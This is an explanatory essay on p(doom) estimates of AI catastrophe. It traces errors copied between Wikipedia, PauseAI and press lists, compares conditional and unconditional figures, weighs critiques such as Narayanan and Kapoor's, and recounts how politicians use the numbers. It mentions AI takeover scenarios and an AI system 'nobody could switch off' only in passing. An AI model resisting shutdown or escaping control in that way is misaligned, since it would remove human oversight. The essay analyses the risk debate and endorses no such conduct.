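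The table's old figure of 50% for Bengio seems to have come from an editor who mistook one of his inputs, the chance of human-level AI within a decade, for his result. The footnote quoted the inputs but left out the 20% that Bengio had derived from them. Editors have now corrected the number and added his own words. They have also footnoted more of the table, from five of 31 entries in March 2026 to 13 of 39 by November. These include notes on the condition attached to Geoffrey Irving's estimate and the ten-year limit on Evan Hubinger's. The table is improving, but two-thirds of its entries still have no footnote.

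### How one list feeds another

Wikipedia gives LeCun's p(doom) as below 0.01% and cites TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, from April 2024. The article doesn't quote LeCun giving a percentage. It calls him one of the "three godfathers of AI", says he works at Meta, and explains that the risk is "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". All of this closely matches the wording on PauseAI's page. The article also gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10% "in the next 20 years", a phrase that appeared in an old version of the PauseAI list. It ends by referring readers to "the list".

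TechRadar therefore probably took LeCun's number from PauseAI. If so, a reader who sees the figure on Wikipedia and PauseAI, then checks it against the TechRadar article, has found the same source three times. LeCun may never have said 0.01%. A compiler could have converted his remark about asteroids into a percentage, and inaccurately, since Toby Ord's estimate of the asteroid risk is about a hundred times smaller than 0.01%.

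PauseAI has also changed its list's entry for Hinton, so someone who copied it at different times would have had three different claims. One version applied his figure to "the next 30 years if unregulated", and another to the next 20 years without that condition. PauseAI now reports that he "recently" said "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity, and had mentioned 10% earlier. Some of the editing was reasonable, because Hinton did change what he said over the years.

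Musk's figure also varies from list to list. Wikipedia now has about 10–20%, Shendruk's table has 10–30%, and Scribner has around 20%. Older copies of Wikipedia's table also have 10–30%, though they cite the same Business Insider article as the current one. The only figure in that article's headline is 20%, and Musk had said about 10% or 20%. All five figures in Shendruk's table, including the 30%, match Wikipedia's from March 2026, so she probably copied them from there. A reader comparing the lists might think Musk had changed his mind, when the compilers were mostly working from the same remark.

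### When 50% and 20% agree

Even a list without mistakes can mislead. Suppose one person says 50%, meaning the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence, and thinks there is a 40% chance of that happening within ten years. The risk by that route is:

0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20

Another person says there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, with no condition. A list would show the first as two and a half times as worried as the second, but their estimates can agree. (The match is only exact if the catastrophe would follow soon after superintelligence arrives, since one that came in year twelve wouldn't count. The first person may also see some risk from less capable AI, which would have to be added.)

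Ord's estimates are a real example. *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a 2023 AI Impacts table by Jeffrey Heninger, lists two from 2020. One is a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. The other is a 20% chance that humanity fails to survive in control of its future if something more intelligent than people appears this century. The two are consistent if he thought such an AI had about an even chance of appearing. Wikipedia lists only the 10%, but an editor who had found the interview with the 20% estimate first could have entered that instead.

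Identical entries can also hide a disagreement. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner break the risk into four probabilities. Transformative AI arrives (p₁), it takes over decision-making (p₂), its aims conflict with human flourishing (p₃), or its aims are good at first but it can't correct them when they go wrong (p₄). Doom can follow from either kind of failure:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

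Someone who puts all four probabilities at 50% gets a result of about 19%. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive, gives a takeover and bad aims a 30% chance each, and puts p₄ at 50% gets about 20%. These two people would look nearly the same in a list. But once transformative AI arrived, the first would put the risk at 37.5%, while the second would still put it at about 20%. The first person would therefore have much more reason to want to stop anyone from building it.

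### What a useful list would include

Wikipedia's table has three entries of exactly 50%. Laid out with the details that usually go missing, they look much less alike.

| Person | Outcome | Condition | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Doom, undefined | Somebody creates superintelligence | None given |
| Emad Mostaque | AI wipes us all out | He seems to assume AI more capable than humans | "Undefined" |
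| Paul Christiano | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Somebody builds powerful AI | Ten years from then |

A complete list would also include every estimate a person has given, with its date, the original wording of the question and answer, and whether the person was allowing for other people's opinions. AI Impacts comes closest. Its table has a column headed "What is Estimated?" and another for whether the estimate is the person's latest. It also has three rows for the researcher Adam Gleave, who in 2019 put the chance of AI causing a significant risk of harm at 60–70% without any safety work, 30–40% with a typical amount and 10–20% with the best. A list with one row per person would omit the most useful part of his answer, which is how much he thought safety work could help.

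Still, AI Impacts calls its page an incomplete early draft, and it has its own mistakes. It marks a 2019 estimate of Christiano's as his most recent, although he published his much longer list in April 2023. In 2019 he was also estimating how much worse the future would be, on average, if people failed to align AI, which isn't a probability.

Other compilers have tried leaving out the ranking. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* prints quotations, so readers can see that Mostaque had no specific time period in mind. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart accompanying a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, sorts people by whether they think outside controls on AI can work and marks those who build or fund the systems. This makes it easier to see why people disagree, though the chart still plots every estimate on one scale from 0 to 100%.

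Some figures can't be made comparable. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* converts estimates into a risk per year, but it doesn't convert the 10% that AI researchers gave in one survey, because the survey gave no time frame. Many entries on Wikipedia and PauseAI also lack one. A blank cell in a "period" column would at least warn readers not to compare them.

### From the lists into papers

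Growiec and Prettner took the estimates in their paper from PauseAI's page. They matched each to invented values of p₁ to p₄ and gave the scenarios names such as "Grok Will Know Better" for Musk's 10–20%. They warn that these values are only illustrations and that readers shouldn't attribute them to the people named.

The estimates themselves raise more problems. The paper says p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within this century, but PauseAI warns that the people on its list use different definitions. The paper lists Hinton at 50%, probably because of PauseAI's "Kinda 50-50". If the economists had used Wikipedia, which gives his all-things-considered view as 10–20%, he would have had the same figure as Musk. The paper puts LeCun at "a confident 0%" in the text but below 0.01% in the table. A footnote says, in the present tense, that Legg "quotes" 5–50%. He isn't on PauseAI's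 list, so this may have come from Wikipedia, where his 2011 answer looks recent.

The most surprising name is Sam Altman's. Growiec and Prettner write that he, Amodei and Musk "mentioned rather high estimates of p(doom) in their interviews", of about 10–25%, but they cite no interview with Altman. PauseAI has no entry for him, the paper's own table of estimates omits him, and Wikipedia lists him at ">0%", which reflects little more than his refusal to give a number. In an early 2023 interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us", but the phrase gives no probability, and someone with a p(doom) of 0.1% could say the same thing.

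In July 2026, three months after the date on this version of the paper, Altman declined to give even a range and called the odds "very low", which is hard to reconcile with 10–25%. He may have given a figure somewhere that the compilers missed, but most likely the economists grouped him with two other chief executives who worry in public and assumed his number was similar.

The mistake does little harm to the paper's argument, because Growiec and Prettner make no forecast. They ask how much risk a planner acting for humanity should accept in return for faster growth, and how much that planner should pay to remove the risk. Neither answer depends on what Altman thinks. The mistake matters more to anyone who cites the paper as evidence of what AI executives believe, since a journal article looks like a better source than a campaign group's website.

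*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* seems to have drawn on Wikipedia. The footnote to its list of experts' odds uses the phrase "existentially catastrophic outcomes", which also appears in the first sentence of Wikipedia's article, and the paper cites Wikipedia for another term. That would explain why the footnote's wording is broader than the main text's, since Wikipedia's table was never limited to extinction.

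### A statistic, a guess or a contest

The way journalists present the lists affects how much readers trust the numbers, and the least accurate way is to treat them as measurements. In 2024, Windows Central described p(doom) as "an equation" for working out how likely AI is to end humanity, and illustrated the article with a list from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. No such equation produced the figures on that list. Growiec and Prettner do have an equation, but they chose its inputs to match numbers that people had already given.

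By autumn 2026, some writers were treating the numbers as guesses. Scribner included a "reality check" saying that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggested that people who find the question too complicated might "just make up a number". Yet Scribner and Shendruk also printed lists of figures. Readers told that the numbers are guesses can still compare them, and a table makes comparison easy.

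Other articles present the list as a contest. TechRadar put LeCun at "the cheeriest end of the p(doom) scale" and Yampolskiy at "the most pessimistic end". The headline of Windows Central's *AI safety researcher warns there's a 99.999999% probability AI will end humanity* adds that Musk "conservatively" lowers Yampolskiy's figure to 20%. Yampolskiy had called Musk's estimate "a bit too conservative", so there was a real disagreement to report. But the headline compares their percentages without giving a period or a condition for either, although Yampolskiy's argument is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence.

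People on the lists sometimes respond to them. On 12 March 2024, Yampolskiy posted "I am at 99.999999%" with a link to PauseAI's page. He was placing himself on a scale where he could see other people's positions, which is different from answering an interview question. The extra nines set him apart from everyone else on the list, but it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish 99.999999% from 99.9%.

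These articles are examples and can't show which treatment is most common. To find out, researchers would need to sample news stories that mention p(doom) and count how many give the outcome, the period and the condition along with the number. They would also need to trace the citations, since several outlets repeating PauseAI's list would otherwise look like several independent reports.

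## Are the numbers made up?

Yes, in the sense that nobody has measured a p(doom) or calculated one from data. Each is a person's judgement, and some who give them, including Geoffrey Hinton, say they are guessing. Critics conclude that the numbers carry no authority and that governments should ignore them. Defenders reply that people act on guesses about one-off events all the time, and that putting a number on a guess makes it easier to criticise. Some of the critics' objections apply only to numbers given without explanation, but others apply to any probability of AI extinction, even a carefully explained one.

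### No past cases, no theory, no track record

The most careful attack on these numbers is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the summer of 2024 by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They ask what could justify such a figure. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they write, people would ask for evidence before taking it seriously. They think a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

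One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Statisticians call those similar drivers a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

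A forecaster can also rely on a tested theory. Nobody has records of an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate how often large ones occur. They can also estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture, partly from data on nuclear weapons tests. The unknowns about AI are how the technology will progress and how well people will govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

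That leaves judgement, which a forecaster could support with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that someone who is good at predicting elections may be no good at predicting alien landings, and that a good record can hide a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports that probability, but the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. By their calculation, the accurate forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

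Those totals assume that the two people forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. So they exaggerate when they call this kind of error "simply empirically undetectable". But testing whether somebody can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-100,000 risk would still take hundreds of thousands of questions, and a high score wouldn't prove that the skill extends to AI.

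Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that one popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the top of their range.

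The argument about scoring is the weaker of these. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The middle value is 0.1%, but the average is about 3.4%. The average is the right figure to act on because there is a one in three chance that the risk is 10%, so reporting 3.4% doesn't exaggerate the risk.

Their conclusion is also narrower than many people who cite it suggest. They accept that unique events can in principle be given probabilities, and they don't mind academics or companies doing this. They object to governments using these estimates to justify costly restrictions, because a government that limits people's freedom should be able to explain why, and an expert's feeling that the risk is about 10% doesn't explain why the restriction is needed.

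### "A hunch with a percent sign"

In September 2026, after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, several writers made blunter versions of the argument. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and said that averaging many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. She contrasted p(doom) with the chance of rain, which forecasters base on physics and long records, and with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on more than a century of aviation data.

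Averaging can help if people's errors differ, because some cancel out. It can't remove a bias that everyone shares, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect there is one. Shendruk's claim that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's has weaker support. She quotes the admission by Grace and colleagues that AI researchers are poor forecasters, but this doesn't show that the public would do as well.

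Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, argues that anyone who announces a probability implies that they have expertise and evidence. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could study infected populations and earlier outbreaks, but nobody has comparable cases to study for human extinction caused by AI. He accepts that sharing probabilities in private helps people compare beliefs, but he wants researchers to warn the public by explaining how things could go wrong, without giving a number. That would remove the false precision but perhaps not much of the fear, since Jacob Coxon's resignation post contained no percentage and drew 150 million views.

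Gold was agreeing with the software engineer Bryan Cantrill. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) writes that in his first year as a student, he and his friends ran into a packed computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading. People screamed and pulled out cables, and the students couldn't stop the panic. The comparison is partly unfair to Hubinger, because the students knew there was no virus and he seems to believe what he wrote. It is fairer as a warning that frightening claims are hard to correct once they have spread.

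Grady Booch, the software engineer, compared his p(doom) to the chance of all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner, which physicists can calculate. An ordinary room holds more than 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. If each is equally likely to be in either half of the room, the chance that they are all in the same half at a given moment is less than 1 in 2^(10²⁵), and the chance that they are all in one corner is smaller still. But the theory behind this calculation applies to gases and can't predict how AI will behave, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, Booch's near-zero estimate is as unsupported as Hubinger's 10%.

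In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) compares the numbers with betting odds. He notes that the blogger Scott Alexander puts AI extinction at between one in five and one in three, which would make it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Pinker means this to sound absurd. But the 2028 nomination, like extinction, can happen only once, and he accepts a probability for it. The important difference is that gamblers can base their odds on past nominations and will lose money if they are wrong.

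### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, was probably the most thorough attempt to get good estimates. It brought together 169 people, including AI experts and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants spent months trying to change each other's minds, and those who succeeded earned money. Narayanan and Kapoor report the tournament's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

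| Group | A quarter gave this or less | Median | A quarter gave this or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. A third group, specialists in existential risk generally, had the highest median, 4.75%, according to Shendruk. Participants argued for months, but the tournament's report concluded that "few minds were changed", even among the most active. In a follow-up study, the researchers traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

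Critics can fairly say that well-informed people who argue for months and barely change their estimates must have very little evidence to share. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI that accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet to run its computers faster. If they had to choose, they would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, because subject experts often forecast worse than trained forecasters.

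Yet the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% isn't reassuring. It is thousands of times Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from asteroids and comets, which governments already spend money to track. The participants also gave their answers in 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the results don't show what the same people would think after four years of rapid progress.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who developed superforecasting and helped organise the tournament, is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which uses AI systems as the forecasters. According to Harford, the forecasts cover losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. The forecast chance of AI killing roughly a billion people is less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Researchers can check the forecasts of smaller disasters without waiting for a catastrophe on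 that scale, which gives the project something like the track record that Narayanan and Kapoor asked for.

A good record on small disasters is doubtful evidence about extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers extrapolating from deaths that AI has already caused, as researchers have done with terrorist attacks. There are too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe current AI, while people who give a high p(doom) are mostly worried about systems that nobody has built yet. The resulting estimate would probably be very low and fail to measure the risk that worries them.

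### Why act on a guess?

Defenders can accept nearly all of this and still think the numbers are useful. A probability doesn't have to be a frequency to guide a decision. Often the decision depends only on whether the risk is high enough to justify a precaution.

Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk, and people consider its drawbacks as bad as a 0.1% chance of extinction (an invented figure). The measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2%. The 2022 median estimates of the superforecasters and the AI experts are both above that, despite the eightfold gap between them, so both groups should accept the measure. If the drawbacks were as bad as a 5% chance of extinction, the risk would have to be above 10%, and both groups should refuse, though Hubinger would accept. A rough estimate of the risk is good enough when a measure's drawbacks are very small or very large, and accuracy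 matters most for the decisions in between.

People who refuse to give a number make these decisions too. A government that leaves AI companies alone is acting as though the risk is too small to justify interfering. Narayanan and Kapoor also judge the risk when they write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* it. A reader pointed out that they can't be confident of this if existential risk is as unknowable as they say. The reader liked their proposal that governments choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also work if the risk is high.

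Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom bears the burden of proof. This works well against a ban on openly released models, which would restrict their users because of a danger that may not exist. It works less well as a defense of the companies, since a company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. Those people could equally demand that the company justify its low estimate of the risk.

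A number also gives other people something to dispute. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because anyone can see who has consistently been right about AI progress. This is a good argument for forecasts about the next few years, but not for forecasts of extinction, because no one would be alive to check them. Still, people can ask someone who says "5%" why it isn't 1%, and they learn something from trying to answer. The speaker of the talk *Will AI end everything?* reported that listeners most often appreciated feeling that they could think about the question themselves rather than defer to others.

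In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), released about a week after the critics' essay, Liron Shapira accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which people revise their probabilities as evidence arrives. The accusation is mostly wrong, because the critics accept such probabilities in principle. They object that there is so little evidence to revise them with that people end up roughly where they started, and the tournament's results support this.

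### Are the numbers marketing?

Critics also accuse people in the industry of giving high numbers because fear sells. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction also advertise how powerful the technology is. Cal Newport, a computer science professor, calls the behaviour "doom trolling", which he defined in an interview on Iowa PBS as AI companies trying to convince their own customers that the products could cause massive devastation. Sebastian Benthall, who develops software for modelling interactions among many agents, found the timing suspicious. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) pointed out that the September warnings came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

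Yet Benthall also notes that these worries are old and helped motivate many of the labs' founders. Newport doesn't think money is the main explanation. In his first response to Hubinger, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing their most dangerous experimental agents with almost no effect on projected revenue. He guessed that they continue because of a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will save or destroy the world. A day later, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he allowed that OpenAI's planned share sale might have contributed to its recklessness, but said that the more he talked to people connected to the companies, the more he thought they meant what they said.

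The science writer Philip Ball reaches a similar conclusion in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He accuses the industry of cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, but adds that the men now seem to believe it themselves. If so, the numbers are sincere, and the critics are really claiming that the people who give them are wrong.

The sacrifices some speakers have made are also evidence of sincerity. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, and Hinton left Google to speak freely, though he was in his mid-seventies and also cited his age. These decisions make a sales pitch an unlikely motive, but they don't show that either man is right, since people often make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

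Commercial interest is a poor predictor of what people say about the odds of catastrophe. Marc Andreessen, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman all stand to profit from AI, but Andreessen said 0%, Amodei said 25% and Altman refused to answer. Since a profit motive could be used to explain all three responses, it doesn't explain much about any of them.

Some people with no lab to promote have given figures in the same range. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, said about 20%, and the philosopher Toby Ord said 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked in government as well as at AI labs, saw about a 50% chance that "we all die" because people develop AI that is smarter than humans (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). But the superforecasters, who also had no lab to promote, gave a median below 1%.

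In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president to say that the speed of AI development should worry people. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, presented the letter as an answer to people who ask whether the fears are just company hype. The organisers excluded anyone with industry ties, including Terence Tao, who supported the letter and hosted Green's post on his blog. Mathematicians have seen how quickly AI has improved at their own subject, which gives them good independent evidence that AI is becoming very capable. But they have no special knowledge of whether such an AI would kill people.

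### Do they distract from present harms?

Many critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from what AI is already doing. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) objected to the focus on a rogue superintelligence, in response to the one-sentence statement on extinction. Shendruk gives examples from a database of more than 1,600 AI incidents, including a self-driving car that hit a child and a fraud that used deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Harford worries that attention is also drawn away from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, since the most dangerous risks may be the ones people stop watching.

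In survey experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from AI's present harms. The roughly 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a person has a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't rule out that legislators or newspaper editors, who have limited time, neglect one problem when they take up another.

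Public opinion in September 2026 fits the experiments, since most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about electricity prices in the same month that Hubinger's number was widely reported. Newport makes a better version of the argument in his follow-up. He thinks the companies' obsession with superintelligence causes present harm, because people who believe they are in a race for humanity's future care less about damage along the way. He cites the attack on Hugging Face, which he blames on OpenAI's haste to do well on a hacking test. On this view, present harms and future catastrophe have the same cause, and someone worried about either should want the companies to be more careful.

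Newport is much less convincing when he says that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away". This is also a forecast about something unprecedented, and he gives no odds or date that would let anyone check it. A reader replied that in early 2026 the best models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test, and that by September they had solved it.

### A mathematician thinks aloud

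Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, had always worried more about climate change than about AI. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who won it in 2026, announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety, and invited Gowers to advise his new institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he accepted because he didn't know how worried to be and thought he should find out.

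He admits that he had avoided the subject, and compares this to never reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because people had told him it would make him a vegetarian. He asks whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, which he says is not an extreme position in some circles, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without trying to reduce it. The 30% is a hypothetical, not his own estimate, so he can ask this without evidence that the figure is right.

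Gowers sorts arguments into layers. The bottom layer is whatever occurs to people when they first think about an issue, the next is the standard replies, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. Andreessen had argued much the same in 2023. The recording never came out, and Gowers suspects this was partly because he had offered little beyond the bottom layer. He now asks readers who dismiss the risk to learn the usual replies and find answers to them. He doesn't try to persuade anyone of a particular view, because he is too uncertain himself.

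Gowers does use one number in earnest. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, so the work would surely be worth doing. This avoids the question of how high p(doom) is, because cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves the same expected number of lives whether it starts at 2% or 50%. But nobody knows whether mathematicians can do this, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn against this kind of calculation. When the whole human race is at stake, even a tiny made-up probability gives an enormous answer. If the true reduction were 0.0001%, the expected number of lives saved would be about eight thousand, and Gowers has no data to tell which figure is right.

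### What an explanation can fix

Even people who explain their p(doom) have no past extinctions to count, no tested theory of how advanced AI behaves, and no record of accurate extinction forecasts to rely on. These are good reasons not to treat any p(doom), including a very low one, as a finding, but they don't show that the risk is small.

Much of the remaining criticism applies only to numbers given without reasons. Shendruk complains that a famous researcher's estimate has nothing behind it except the researcher's reputation. That is true when the researcher gives no reasons. Motives then matter so much because listeners who can't examine the reasoning have to decide whether to trust the speaker. If the speaker gives reasons, other people can check them regardless of who profits.

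Benthall suggests laying the reasons out by treating risk as the product of the hazard, how much is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. With a virus that AI helped to design, the immediate hazard is the virus. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody releases one and a 2% chance that it then kills everyone (both figures are invented). The risk of extinction by that route is 0.2%. An AI researcher may know something about the 10%, but the 2% is a question for epidemiologists, and Benthall thinks AI researchers are too ready to answer it themselves. Someone who sees only the 0.2% can't tell that part of it depends on epidemiology. He also argues that a world which feared such viruses would spend more on public health, which would help whether or not AI was involved.

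Even an accurate number may leave out what people most need to know. Harford retells the story of a mainframe computer manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously asked what kinds of machines would supply it. The forecast could have been exactly right, and the company would still have failed to foresee laptops. Similarly, a government that learned that p(doom) was 8% would still need to know whether the danger was a virus, a war or an AI system that nobody could switch off.

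Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their methods and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. Hubinger's one-line estimate doesn't meet that standard. Paul Christiano's 2023 list of probabilities comes closer. His numbers rest on no more data than Hubinger's, but a reader who disagrees can point to the specific probabilities they dispute.

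## How do politicians and regulators use the numbers?

Politicians ask experts for their p(doom), quote experts' figures, and sometimes dismiss all such estimates, but they seldom give their own. The best-known figure from a serving official is still the roughly 15% that Lina Khan gave in 2023. In September 2026, after one Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction and another put the odds at more than 10%, dozens of members of Congress called for action. Most of the bills they pointed to were already under way. One of Senator Bernie Sanders's bills quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20%, but none of its rules depend on that number.

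### Chuck Schumer asks the room

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on the risks of AI. According to attendees cited in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, he began by asking everyone for their p(doom). The answers varied widely, and some people declined to answer. One participant called the exercise "kind of surreal". Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but wouldn't tell Axios his own number.

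Given who attended, the estimates were almost certain to vary widely. The Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 outside participants. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had said about 20% that July; Malo Bourgon, who runs Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Martin Casado, a partner at Marc Andreessen's investment firm; and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios explained p(doom) as the probability of artificial general intelligence being "disastrous for humanity", which is loose enough that the participants may not all have been estimating the same thing.

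Asking for numbers was still a reasonable way to start, because Schumer had 15 guests and needed to find out quickly where they disagreed. He told reporters afterwards that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophic risks than he had expected. He may have learned this from their numbers or from the discussion that followed.

The setting discouraged honest answers, though, because an employee of an AI company had to choose a figure in front of competitors, critics and the senators who might regulate the company. A secret ballot would have avoided this, and Schumer could have published the results without naming anyone. Without published results, senators who weren't there can't use the answers, and nobody can ask the same people again to see whether they have become more worried.

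When Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk about killer robots in March 2025, he did it in public, so everyone could hear the answer.

### Lina Khan's 15%

Khan gave her estimate of about 15% on the podcast Hard Fork while she chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law. Her estimate was about three times the median answer in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. It was a personal opinion with no legal effect, because the FTC can sue companies for deceiving customers but has no power to decide how much extinction risk is acceptable.

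A few technical specialists who have published estimates have also worked for governments. Paul Christiano posted his probabilities a year before he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, who gave 50% in October 2026, has worked at the British equivalent. Both gave their numbers as researchers, not on behalf of a government.

Elected politicians have mostly described the risk in words rather than numbers, so comparing their views requires grading their statements. Oz Amram did this for a website he announced in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026). By his count, 42 senators (42%) and 120 House members (28%) in the next Congress have made statements that take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Claude, an AI model, assigned the first grades. Amram then checked nearly all the senators himself but was less thorough with the House, so the House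 figure is rougher.

Schumer, who once asked everyone in a room for their odds, gets a B. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging him for the Senate Democratic leadership, gets an A for remarks such as "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today." Such a remark is safer for a politician than a number. A senator who said 15% would have to explain why they spent most of their time on other issues, while an estimate of 1% might look complacent after the next accident.

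### Bernie Sanders and "10 to 20 percent"

Sanders has used Hinton's number more persistently than any other politician in this record, but at first he cited Hinton without it. In late 2025, Sanders's *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* reported Hinton's view that it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people. In a Senate speech on 25 February 2026 (*Congressional Record*, 2026), Sanders said Hinton and others had told him there was "a real chance" that humans could lose control to AI.

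The percentage appeared a month later, in a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. Sanders then used it twice at a public discussion on Capitol Hill at the end of April, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. In his opening remarks he quoted Hinton as saying there was a "10 to 20% chance for AI to wipe us out", and he then asked his panel whether people like Hinton were exaggerating. The Indian newspaper Kashmir Reader reported that he also cited the figure in a post on X that week.

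Sanders gave no time horizon on either occasion, possibly because his source didn't include one. The words "wipe us out" match what Hinton told the podcaster Steven Bartlett in June 2025, when Hinton didn't give a period either. But Hinton had earlier applied the same range to the next thirty years, which would matter to a listener deciding whether to support an immediate halt to construction.

The caveats Sanders left out matter more. Hinton has called his figures "gut feelings", but Sanders introduced him as a Nobel Prize winner and the godfather of AI, which made the number sound like a research finding. Sanders also left out Hinton's higher personal estimate, which made Hinton sound less worried than he is. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, one of Sanders's panellists, told the audience that this estimate was more like 50%, "a coin flip", and that Hinton lowered it because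 of what other experts think.

The panelists gave even higher numbers. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, said that Hinton was sugarcoating the danger and that the risk of ending "civilization as we know it" was probably a lot higher than 20% if companies continued without any regulation. This was a restrained answer, since he had put his p(doom) above 90% in a debate. Krueger put the risk above 50% "if we don't do anything". Sanders replied, "That is very comforting," and went on to the next question without asking what period the figure covered.

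Krueger also told the audience that most AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. That claim is too strong, because Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% for two versions of their question.

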